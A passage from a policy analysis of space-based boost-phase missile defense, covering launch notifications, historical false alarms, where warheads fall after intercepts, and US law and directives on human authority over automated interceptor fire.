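Governments can also announce launches in advance. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload will come down. It remains valid for four days, and the country doesn't have to report a delay within that period. That is precise enough to reassure a general, but a computer program would have to treat any rocket from the launch area as the announced one for four days.

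The agreement covers only missiles and only two countries. More than 140 governments have joined the broader Hague Code of Conduct, which dates from 2002, and promised to announce both missile and space launches, though the promise isn't legally binding. China, Iran and North Korea haven't joined. China and Iran made 93 of the 110 launches in 2025 that an American defense would have had most reason to examine. But China usually warns pilots and ships to stay clear of falling rocket stages, which gives outsiders the approximate time and direction of a launch.

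Agreements to announce missile tests can also lapse or become uncertain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had its own rules for announcing tests. After President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had stopped all exchanges under the treaty, including test warnings. A day later he clarified that Russia would still give notice under the 1988 agreement (Isachenkov, *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*). He would not say whether that agreement covered every test that New START had, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023). In June 2023, TASS quoted him as saying that both countries would keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement.

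New START expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace it, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The 1988 launch notification agreement is separate and didn't expire with it. But the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko still saw a need to argue that day for continuing the notices, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*.

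A government's advance notice of a launch can be wrong. In November 2023 North Korea told Japan that it would launch a satellite during a period starting at midnight, but launched it more than an hour early. An automated system that relied on the notice would have treated the rocket as unannounced.

An attacker might also announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead. One missile hidden this way would make a poor first strike, because the United States could still retaliate with nearly all its weapons. The trick makes more sense for a decapitation attack, or for a small country that wants to be sure of hitting one city. A cautious defense could compare the rocket's heading with the announced one, but that wouldn't help with a launch from Plesetsk toward a polar orbit.

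### Levels of alert

The defense could also require less evidence before firing when an attack seems more likely. Gen. Guetlein said in September 2026 that Golden Dome's command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

Statistics support this. In the earlier hypothetical, only one rocket in 30,000 was an attack, so most decisions to fire were mistakes. Suppose instead that a war has begun and one in ten rockets from the enemy's territory is an attack. With the same one-in-a-thousand error rate, a decision to fire would be right about 99 percent of the time.

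Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who would decide that a threat has accelerated, what the system would do with a track that looks like both a launch and debris, and what would happen once an adversary learned what makes the system more automated. Their preferred model is Israel's civil-defense command, which can send warnings within seconds of a radar detection because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. But a false siren in Israel only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, and Golden Dome would have no comparable record of real ICBM attacks to learn from.

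A crisis can also make harmless launches more common. Governments test missiles to show resolve, and a country that has lost satellites in a war may hurry to replace them. But a surprise attack would come while the alert level was low. The American Physical Society's 2003 *BPI Report* avoided this problem by assuming that the defense was already on full alert.

### Two false alarms

Early on September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites signaled that the United States had launched an ICBM, followed by four more. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command center near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. He didn't think the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected off high clouds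 as rocket plumes.

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorize a nuclear strike. After several minutes, the track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Accounts differ on how seriously Russian leaders took the alarm.

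In both cases, people used minutes that a boost-phase defense doesn't have. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds would have reached a rocket like the Norwegian one before anyone in Moscow could be sure where it was going. The notice would have prevented a mistake only if someone had entered it in the software.

Petrov's main argument also wouldn't work for a defense against North Korea, because North Korea could plausibly attack with five missiles. The 1983 alarm would have satisfied even the stricter rule that an isolated interceptor should fire only when it detects at least two missiles. Better sensors would help, but they can still pick up sunlight reflected off high clouds.

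The comparison is limited because Petrov and Yeltsin were dealing with warnings that could have led to a nuclear strike, while a boost-phase defense would only fire interceptors. If it fired at a reflection, the kill vehicles would find nothing to hit. The two episodes are also famous because people judged correctly. Air-defense crews have shot down airliners after misjudging what they saw, so extra time doesn't guarantee a good decision.

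### An accidental launch

Supporters of missile defense have long argued that it could stop a missile launched by accident or by a rogue officer. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 called for a defense against a limited attack, which the American Physical Society says was understood to include an accidental or unauthorized launch of one or a few Russian or Chinese ICBMs.

The risk of an accidental launch is a good argument for putting interceptors in orbit, since boost-phase weapons on land, ships or aircraft can't reach missiles deep inside Russia or China. An accident would probably involve very few missiles, and an orbital defense costs least when it only has to stop a few. Deterrence doesn't help, because nobody in authority has chosen to attack. Since an accident can happen on any day, the interceptors would have to be ready to fire all the time.

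An accidental attack is the kind that looks most like a harmless launch. A single rocket rises in peacetime, without warning, from a country that launches satellites and tests missiles. Any rule strict enough to spare an unannounced test, such as waiting for a second missile or a higher alert level, would also let the accidental missile through. To stop that missile, the defense has to be willing to fire on very weak evidence in peacetime, when a mistake would be hardest to explain.

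Waiting for midcourse looks better after an accidental launch than in most other cases. The other government would have every reason to call Washington, and a call ten minutes after launch would still leave time to use the interceptors in Alaska. Russian officials might even describe the decoys on board. The midcourse defense might still fail, and an unauthorized launch might leave Moscow as confused as Washington, but the United States would at least know what it was shooting at.

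Countries with missiles could also reduce the risk by fitting them with a radio-controlled self-destruct device, as they do for flight tests. Militaries have resisted this for deployed missiles because an enemy might learn the code.

### Which mistake is worse

A missed warhead could do far more immediate harm than a mistaken shot. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear explosion over a major American city could kill a million people. Wrongly destroying a satellite launcher might cost a few hundred million dollars and kill no one. On that comparison, the defense should fire even when a launch is very unlikely to be an attack.

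Failing to fire because of uncertainty can also be deadly on a smaller scale. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, where an enemy drone arrived as a friendly one was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

The choice can be written as a simple formula. If W is the expected harm from a wrongful shot and M is the harm that a shot would prevent in a real attack, firing is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds

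p = W / (W + M)

The answers depend heavily on W, as these hypothetical cases show:

| Harm from a wrongful shot | Deaths prevented in a real attack | Fire if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to 1,000 deaths | 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 percent risk of a war that kills 100 million | 1,000,000 | 50 percent |
| The same, but midcourse defenses would stop half of such attacks | 500,000 | 67 percent |

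In the earlier peacetime example, a decision to fire had about a 3 percent chance of being right. That is high enough to justify firing in the first case but far too low in the other two. The main disagreement is therefore about how China or Russia would respond to losing a rocket. The American Physical Society says only that the consequences of firing by mistake "could be very serious", partly because many interceptions would occur over China. A warhead that got through could also lead to a larger war, which would raise M and strengthen the case for firing.

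If the rocket carried a crew, the harm would be much greater. EveryLaunch's *Every launch this week* (2026) listed a Chinese crewed flight, Shenzhou 24, for November 25, with the first Pakistani astronaut expected on board. Crewed spacecraft have escape systems, and in 2018 two people survived a Soyuz rocket failure about two minutes after launch. But a kill vehicle would strike at around 10 km/s without warning, and a hit near the capsule would probably kill the crew. If the astronauts died, perhaps on live television, China's leaders would find it hard to accept an American apology and do nothing, and they might suspect that the shot was deliberate.

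Shooting down a crewed space launch is one of the easier mistakes to prevent. China and Russia each launch astronauts only about twice a year, from known pads and usually at announced times. The defense could forbid interceptors from firing at anything that rises from those pads during the launch window. To exploit the ban, an attacker would have to put a missile on or beside a crewed launch pad, in full view of satellites, and would gain only a few hours a year when the defense could not fire at it.

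## Where warheads and debris fall after an intercept

Intercepting a real attack can still harm a country that has no part in the conflict. When an interceptor stops a missile's engine early, the warhead keeps the speed it has already gained and lands short of its target, possibly still able to explode. This problem, known as shortfall, was one of the six main conclusions of the American Physical Society's 2003 study, as Physics Today reported at the time.

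### Why the warhead usually survives

A 50 kg kill vehicle closing at 10 km/s carries as much energy as about 600 kg of TNT. Barton and colleagues calculate that this is almost 60 times the energy needed to destroy a booster. But the warhead is a separate, much tougher object at the front of the missile, built to survive reentry and often attached by only a few explosive bolts. Many rockets have blown up during tests, by accident or on a safety officer's command, and these explosions suggest that a warhead can survive one intact.

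The kill vehicle could aim at the warhead instead, but it would have to strike within 10 to 20 cm of its aim point, compared with about 50 cm for the booster, and the attacker could hide the warhead's exact position under a long nose cover. Designers have also tried making the kill vehicle wider, and one American experiment carried a plastic sheet that inflated on a frame just before impact. A sheet 2 meters across and 0.67 mm thick would do severe damage, but it would weigh about 3 kg without its frame. By Wright's formulas, that mass would add at least 80 kg to each satellite. Nobody has shown that such a sheet would work on a kill vehicle swerving at 15 g.

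A warhead that survives an intercept might not explode. Some nuclear weapons arm only after sensing the acceleration of a normal flight, which an early hit would cut short. Outsiders don't know whether North Korean warheads have this feature, so a defense can't count on it.

### Siberia, the Arctic Ocean or Quebec

Where a warhead lands depends on exactly when the thrust ends, because a missile gains range very quickly near burnout. On the shortest path from northern North Korea to Boston, a warhead that flies less than about 900 km lands in China. Beyond that, it lands in Russia up to about 3,600 km, in the Arctic Ocean up to about 6,000 km, and in Canada up to about 10,200 km, where New England begins. These distances ignore the Earth's rotation.

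Barton and colleagues calculated how far the warhead would fly for three model missiles: a liquid-fuel one that burns for 240 seconds, and two solid-fuel ones, S1 and S2, that both burn for 170. Combining their ranges with the distances above gives approximate landing areas for each moment at which the thrust might end:

| Warhead lands in | Liquid-fuel model | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia or China | before 220 s | before 120 s | before 142 s |
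| Arctic Ocean | 220–230 s | 120–147 s | 142–157 s |
| Canada | 230–238 s | 147–165 s | 157–167 s |

(The 120-second figure for S1 is an extrapolation.)

China is the least likely place for a live warhead to land, because an intercept would have to end the missile's thrust about a minute and a half after launch, before most orbiting interceptors could arrive. North Korea is in almost no danger, because by the time of an intercept the warhead is moving too fast to land there.

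After an intercept, a warhead aimed at the West Coast would generally fall into the Pacific. One aimed at the middle of the United States would usually pass over Russia and then Alaska, with only a narrow stretch of sea between them. Missiles fired from Iran at the East Coast would cross Europe, and many would also cross Greenland or Iceland before reaching Canada.

### Trying to hit the ocean

The defense could try to time the intercept so that the warhead falls into the sea. For the liquid-fuel model aimed at Washington, Barton and colleagues find a window of 10 to 15 seconds. For missiles aimed at the American interior, the window is 10 seconds or less, unless the defense is willing to let the warhead fall on wilderness.

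Uncertainty about the missile narrows the window further. S1 and S2 have the same burn time, but S2 gains more of its speed at the end. If the defense can't tell which one it faces, only an intercept between about 142 and 147 seconds puts the warhead in the Arctic Ocean in both cases. The engine might also keep burning briefly after the hit. In the last five seconds of the liquid-fuel model's flight, each extra second of thrust adds about 850 km to the warhead's range.

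A defense that fires at the first firing solution gives up most of its control over the timing. The impact then comes whenever the nearest interceptor can get there. Suppose an S1 is heading for Boston and the defense fires at 45 seconds, using the American Physical Society's standard 4 km/s interceptor:

| Distance the interceptor must cover | Time of impact | Warhead lands in |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 115 s | Siberia |
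| 300 km | 140 s | Arctic Ocean |
| 400 km | 165 s | southern Quebec |

Where the warheads and debris fall depends on where the satellites happen to be when North Korea launches. Three-quarters of the area within an interceptor's range lies in the outer half of that range, so the interceptor is more likely to start far away and arrive late.

Waiting to fire can help when an interceptor is close, but an interceptor 400 km away does not have 30 seconds to spare. If the defense in the first row held fire for 30 seconds and the distance stayed at 200 km, the interceptor would hit the missile at 145 seconds. The warhead would fall into the Arctic Ocean whether the missile was an S1 or an S2, and an officer would have had those 30 seconds to think.

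Correcting the timing in flight is harder. The interceptor's booster burns out about 41 seconds after firing, when the defense may still not know the missile's target. After that, only the kill vehicle can adjust, and the usual guidance methods steer it into the missile without controlling when it arrives. In a preliminary analysis, Barton and colleagues found that these methods would at best correct about half of a timing error and might sometimes make it worse. A kill vehicle that could speed up or slow down to correct its timing would need more fuel.

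### Warheads built to explode when struck

An attacker can also build a warhead to explode when an interceptor hits the missile, which engineers call salvage fuzing. The fuze has to work fast, since a kill vehicle moving at 10 km/s covers a meter in a ten-thousandth of a second. A hit on the booster gives the fuze a little more time, because the shock must travel several meters through the missile to reach the warhead. The American Physical Society says a crude warhead might go off even without this fuze if its designers didn't make it safe against a violent collision.

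The warhead would probably explode more than 100 km above northeastern China. People below would escape the blast, so the explosion would be less deadly than a live warhead landing on a town. But a nuclear explosion at that height emits a radio pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. In 1962, an American test 400 km above the Pacific knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and its lingering radiation disabled several satellites over the following months.

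The flash would be the most urgent problem for the defense. It could blind the infrared sensors tracking other missiles from the same salvo, and the disturbed upper atmosphere could interrupt radio links to interceptors already in flight. The radiation would then threaten the remaining interceptors each time they passed through it. Designers can harden satellites against radiation, but this adds some mass and expense.

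North Korea would have reasons to hesitate before using such a fuze. The pulse would hit China, its most important partner, and a fuze that responds to shocks might set off the warhead if the missile broke up just after launch. But these risks might not deter a government that had already decided to fire nuclear missiles at the United States.

### Debris and the midcourse defense

A boost-phase hit can leave an intact warhead surrounded by pieces of its own booster. This debris can help hide the warhead from the midcourse defense, an effect attackers might otherwise seek by breaking up a spent stage on purpose. The collision may also set the warhead tumbling, or leave it attached to part of a fuel tank, so that it no longer looks or moves like a normal warhead to the midcourse sensors. Barton and colleagues conclude that a boost-phase intercept may "in some cases be detrimental to the midcourse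 defense".

This matters most when the hit comes too late to stop the warhead from reaching the United States. A warhead that will fall short doesn't threaten Americans, but the midcourse defense might still try to stop it to protect Canadians. There are only 44 interceptors in silos, and more missiles might be on the way, so someone would have to decide whether to fire several interceptors at a warhead heading for Quebec. Sensors probably couldn't tell whether that warhead still worked, since serious internal damage may not be visible from outside.

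Other debris is less dangerous. Most of the fragments would burn up because, unlike the warhead, they have no heat shield. The American Physical Society expects the interceptors' spent final stages, and any kill vehicles that miss, to come down in China or Russia. An interceptor fired from orbit keeps much of its satellite's speed, so one that misses may travel thousands of kilometers farther or remain in orbit for a while.

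### Whether thinly populated land is a good enough answer

The American Physical Society says shortfall is less serious because it would happen during a nuclear war and the warhead would probably explode over an area with few people.

This is a strong argument in a deliberate North Korean attack. A warhead that reached a large American city could kill a million people, while most of eastern Siberia and northern Canada is nearly empty. On the route to Boston, the point where an S1 warhead would land takes about 18 seconds to cross Canada and is over the more densely populated south for only the last one or two seconds. But those last seconds come just before the deadline for saving Boston, when an interceptor at the edge of its range would arrive. The warhead in the 400 km example would land about 500 km short of Boston, near the cities along the St. Lawrence River.

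The argument is weaker for an accidental launch. If Russia launched a single missile by mistake in peacetime, an intercept might drop several live warheads on Canada. Saving an American city could still be worth that risk. But the Canadian government would face a nuclear explosion caused partly by an American decision, and it could reasonably ask why the United States hadn't first called Moscow and waited for a midcourse shot.

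If the defense shot down a harmless rocket by mistake, the rocket's upper stages and payload would still fall, some of them perhaps carrying toxic fuel, though there would be no nuclear warhead. The wreckage would probably land outside any area that the launching country had warned ships and aircraft to avoid. With no war under way, the defending country could not justify the damage as an act of war.

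### Consent, liability and warning

Canada is the country most likely to agree to some of this risk in advance. It shares a military command with the United States, NORAD, which warns both countries of attacks from the air and space. Gen. Gregory Guillot leads both NORAD and US Northern Command, and he told senators that Northern Command drives the development of Golden Dome's operational requirements. He therefore answers to both governments for warning and could ask for those requirements to limit where warheads may fall.

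CSIS's *Canada's Role in the Golden Dome* says it is unclear what Canada's involvement in the program would look like or how much protection it would receive. In Breaking Defense (2026), Kirsten Hillman, speaking as Canada's ambassador to Washington, described her country as investing in the defense of its own territory and sovereignty while working with the Americans. An agreement on shortfall could be fairly simple. The United States could treat Canada as part of the defended area and plan to hit missiles early enough to spare it.

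Keeping a solid-fuel missile's warhead out of Canada would cost about as much as protecting the northern American cities. Barton and colleagues put the deadline for doing so at 155 seconds, though their own figures suggest that an S1 would have to be hit earlier. Moving the deadline for a Hwasong-18 from 165 to 155 seconds would raise the constellation from 1,600 interceptors to about 2,000 and make the warhead more likely to fall on Russia.

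Russia and China are very unlikely to consent, so the United States would have to rely on a legal defense afterward. It could claim self-defense against North Korea, but that doesn't settle what it owes a third country. It could also plead necessity, meaning it had no other way to avert a grave danger. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, this plea fails if the act seriously harms another country's essential interests, which a nuclear explosion on its territory presumably would.

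Liability is clearest for the interceptors. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Liability for a North Korean warhead is less clear because North Korea launched it but the United States changed where it landed, and the convention's drafters weren't thinking of missiles shot down in wartime.

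Warning is more practical, because the defense could estimate the landing point soon after the engine stopped. The warhead would take roughly 15 minutes to reach Siberia and half an hour to reach southern Quebec, long enough for many people to take shelter if officials had prepared the message. NORAD could pass the warning to Canada at once. Washington would also need to call Moscow quickly, because Russian radars might detect the warhead and Russian commanders might mistake it for an American one. A 1971 agreement already commits Washington and Moscow to tell each other immediately about unexplained nuclear incidents that could lead to war.

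### Choosing where the risk falls

Even an officer with 30 seconds to decide couldn't judge shortfall well. At 75 seconds, nobody knows exactly where the missile is going, when the interceptor will hit it, or how quickly the engine will stop. The people who write the firing rules would therefore have to make the choice months or years earlier.

Whoever sets the firing rules has to weigh American, Canadian and Russian lives against each other. They could tell the software to fire as soon as possible and accept whatever happens to the warhead. If an interceptor is close enough to allow a delay, they could have the software wait so that the warhead falls in the Arctic Ocean, at some risk of missing the missile altogether. They could also forbid late intercepts that would probably drop a warhead on southern Canada, but some missiles would then reach American cities.

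Deciding in advance lets officials compare the options calmly and consult the countries at risk. Canada, for example, could negotiate over the firing rule before the United States installed it. But consultation would require the United States to disclose at least roughly when its interceptors fire and which areas it is prepared to endanger. An attacker who learned those details could choose routes on which the software would not fire.

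## US law and policy on automated engagement

Officials who write the firing rules must comply with a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and one sentence of a 1987 defense act on boost-phase defenses. The Pentagon can revise or waive its directive, but only Congress can change the statute.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and still seemed to be current in July 2026, when Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) called for updating the directive's definitions.

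Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An interceptor that waits for an officer's approval is therefore semi-autonomous. An interceptor that fires unless an officer stops it is autonomous, and is also classed as "operator-supervised" if the officer can end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

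The definition of a target group affects how an officer could handle a salvo. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft doesn't. By analogy, ten missiles that have just risen from one launch area would probably count. An officer could then approve all ten with one key press and let the software assign the interceptors and time each shot, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if a president gave the software standing permission to fire at a class of future targets, such as any missile that rises from North Korea tonight.

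The directive's best-known clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for carrying this ambiguity over from the 2012 text. A program manager could argue that a boost-phase interceptor with no decision time complies, because commanders exercise their judgment when they write the firing conditions and switch the system on.

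Other, more specific clauses require the weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for more instructions. Permission that lasts 10 to 15 minutes and covers one launch area would fit this requirement well. The Department of Defense's 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing contact. That rule would have covered a satellite-based interceptor that needs an officer's approval to fire. The 2023 version has no such rule, so designers have more freedom to decide what an interceptor does when it loses contact.

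The directive also requires programs to reduce "unintended engagements", which would include shooting down a satellite launcher, to an acceptable level. It adds that an acceptable level doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which would require never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum reliability thresholds. Without a published threshold for orbital interceptors, outsiders can't tell whether one wrongful shot in 1,000 launches would be acceptable.

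### The senior review and who escapes it

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check the legal review and whether the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need.

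For smaller programs, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so a company might fly an early prototype before the officials have looked at it. But if the military used that prototype operationally, that would count as fielding and require the second approval.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. An interceptor system that requires approval to fire in peacetime but can fire by itself in war has such a mode, so it would need the review even if nobody expected to use that mode.

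Another exemption covers certain defenses against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It suits weapons such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles. An orbiting interceptor meets some of its conditions much better than others:

| Condition | Phalanx on a warship | Interceptor in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| An operator supervises it | Yes | Only if an officer can stop the engagement in time |
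| It engages materiel, not people | Yes | Yes, when it is aimed at a missile |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Yes |
| It provides local defense | Yes | Doubtful |
| It protects an installation or platform with people in it | Yes | Doubtful if it protects a whole country |

The 2012 exemption covered the static defense of manned installations and the onboard defense of manned platforms. The 2023 version added "networked defense", in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the installation it protects. Golden Dome's lawyers could argue that this covers space-based interceptors, because the program's first stage is meant to guard against a decapitation attack and a command center in Washington is a manned installation. The wording does not expressly exclude a weapon that is over another country when it fires.

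The argument is weak because the exemption covers only local defense. An interceptor over North Korea would be about 11,000 km from Washington, and when it fired, nobody would know whether the missile was heading for the command center or for Los Angeles. If that counted as local defense, almost any defense would. An autonomous orbital interceptor therefore probably needs the senior review. But the exemption only determines who has to approve the weapon. Whether or not it is exempt, the weapon must allow appropriate human judgment, and the review does not rule out automatic firing.

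### Section 224 of the 1987 defense act

Congress has addressed boost-phase defense more directly. In April 1984, Reagan administration officials told senators that a defense against Soviet missiles might have to react too quickly for the president to take part. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process.

Section 224 of Public Law 100-180, the defense authorization act of December 4, 1987, forbids federal agencies to plan for, fund or support a command-and-control system that would let a boost-phase or post-boost-phase defense against ballistic missiles open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010) prints the section in full.

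The section covers the ascent phase as well as boost, because "post-boost" is the usual name for the period in which a missile releases its warheads. It doesn't cover midcourse. It should apply to Golden Dome too, because its text isn't limited to the Strategic Defense Initiative, although the Code's heading for the section mentions that program. It also applies from the planning stage, well before the directive's first review.

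The requirement for an "affirmative" decision seems to rule out a system that fires at the end of a countdown unless an officer cancels, because an officer who does nothing hasn't made a decision. The restriction also covers any system that "would permit" automatic fire, so an automatic mode could break the law even if it stays switched off in peacetime.

The law is less clear about when the person has to decide. On a strict reading, someone must decide after the satellites detect a particular attack. On a loose reading, a general who activates the system in a crisis has already made the affirmative decision, and the software only carries it out. The strict reading seems closer to the law's purpose. If switching the system on were enough, almost any automatic weapon would satisfy section 224, since someone switches on every weapon at some point. Even the strict reading allows a fast decision,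 because the law doesn't require a separate one for each missile and the appropriate authority could be a captain on watch.

A designer might also try to satisfy section 224 without reducing the interceptor's reach. The interceptor would leave its satellite automatically at 45 seconds, but the kill vehicle would steer into the missile only if an officer approved during the flight. Against a Hwasong-18, the officer could have up to 110 seconds to decide. Because the intercept would require approval, rather than going ahead unless an officer called it off, a broken communications link would prevent it. A lawyer could object that launching the interceptor already counts as opening fire, and the text of section 224 doesn't clearly settle the question.

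### Whether section 224 is still in force

The newer edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which includes a law of December 2024, replaces the sentence with a past-tense summary saying that section 224 "prohibited" such funding. The past tense doesn't mean Congress repealed the section, because the editors summarize many old provisions this way and name the repealing law when there is one. The 2010 edition, for example, lists the 1996 repeal of the same act's section 226, which restricted the deployment of missile defenses. Neither edition lists a repeal or amendment of section 224, and the section has no expiry date.

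Section 224 was therefore almost certainly still law at the end of 2024. Its status is less certain since the defense act of December 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee said its version of that act would repeal or amend more than 100 provisions to streamline weapons buying and remove outdated requirements. Section 224 appears in the Code as a note to a section on weapons procurement schedules, so it could easily have been among them. If it was repealed, the Pentagon's directive would be the main remaining limit on automatic fire.

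If section 224 is still in force, Congress would probably have to enforce it through funding and audits, because a private citizen would have trouble persuading a court that an unlawful software design had injured them personally.

### What Congress has added since

In later acts, Congress has mostly pressed the Pentagon to build interceptors. In December 2017 it directed the Missile Defense Agency to develop a regionally focused space-based layer capable of boost-phase defense, if money was available. It wanted a plan that included a test bed for evaluating fire control from detection to intercept and that could lead to a live-fire intercept in fiscal 2022. That intercept never took place. The text does not specify who may order the interceptor to fire.

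President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025. It rewrote national missile defense policy to match Golden Dome, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The act also bans buying interception as a privatized or subscription service, according to Goss's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. A contractor therefore can't run its own constellation and sell shots to the government, but the ban doesn't specify whether an officer or the government's own software decides to fire. The act withholds some of the Pentagon's travel money and other funds until the Pentagon delivers an independent report on space-based missile defense, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025).

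According to the space newsletter Payload, the Pentagon must also send Congress an annual report on Golden Dome that includes a request for any new legal authority needed to operate it. If officials believe section 224 is an obstacle, this report is the natural place to ask for a change. An open request would at least let Congress debate automatic fire before the interceptors are in orbit.

Congress is considering broader rules for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on the Senate committee's version in July. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes legislation, the bill would require rules on testing and human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes a weapon with autonomous functions, which is earlier than the directive's senior review.

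*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. That is enough time to press a key, but probably not to check whether the computer is right. The rule might not cover boost-phase defense, because ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems and intercepting an unmanned missile may not count as lethal. If it did apply, an orbital defense would need fairly few extra interceptors. By the same scaling used for longer delays, the constellation for one Hwasong-18 would grow from 1,600 interceptors to about 1,770.

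### Why the nuclear rule doesn't apply

The United States has a firmer policy on nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

These rules cover the use of American nuclear weapons. A space-based interceptor carries no warhead, so firing one isn't a use of nuclear weapons, even if the target is a nuclear missile. The rules would have covered earlier American interceptors. The Safeguard system, which the Army operated briefly in the mid-1970s, was designed to destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions.

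Firing an interceptor by mistake would do far less direct harm than launching a nuclear strike by mistake, which is a good reason to treat the two decisions differently. But they are connected, because the satellites that guide interceptors would also warn the president of an attack. If the software fired at several rockets before anyone had checked them, the president might take the firing itself as evidence of an attack.

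### Authority over today's interceptors

The existing ground-based interceptors rely on some delegation. National Guard soldiers in Colorado and Alaska operate the system. According to public accounts, the commander of US Northern Command has the authority to fire, under rules that the president and the defense secretary approve in advance. The exact conditions are classified, including how hard the commander would first try to reach the president.

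The soldiers use software that tracks the warheads and proposes how to use the interceptors, but people still order the launch. An orbital defense wouldn't have the few minutes that this chain of command needs. Even if a person still ordered the launch, that authority would have to move from a four-star general to an officer already watching the screen.

### Eisenhower's air-defense weapons

The United States has previously given junior personnel a dangerous defensive weapon and permission to use it. In the 1950s, the Air Force expected Soviet bombers to arrive with too little warning for a president to approve each interception. It planned for fighters to fire the Genie, an unguided rocket with a 1.5-kiloton nuclear warhead, into bomber formations. In April 1956, President Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons for air defense over the United States and its approaches.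 By the end of 1959, he had also given senior commanders limited authority to retaliate if they couldn't reach him after an attack.

Nobody is known to have fired one of these air-defense weapons by mistake, but there were close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the alarm for war instead, and pilots started toward the runway in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove out flashing his lights to stop them.

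Eisenhower's decision shows that a president can deliberately delegate the authority to fire in defense and keep the arrangement working for years. It is a weaker precedent for orbital interceptors because he delegated to people. A pilot had to find the bomber, and commanders could recall the pilot on the way. The permission also covered mainly American airspace and its approaches, where an unidentified bomber was much less likely to have an innocent explanation than a rocket rising from a Chinese spaceport.

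The wider instructions also remained secret until the 1990s. Officials could debate them calmly among themselves, but the public and most of Congress had no part in it.

### Patriot in 2003

Operators of the Patriot air-defense system can approve each shot or supervise while the system fires automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

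On March 23 a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider radar picture. The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

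On April 2 another Patriot unit detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers readied, without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

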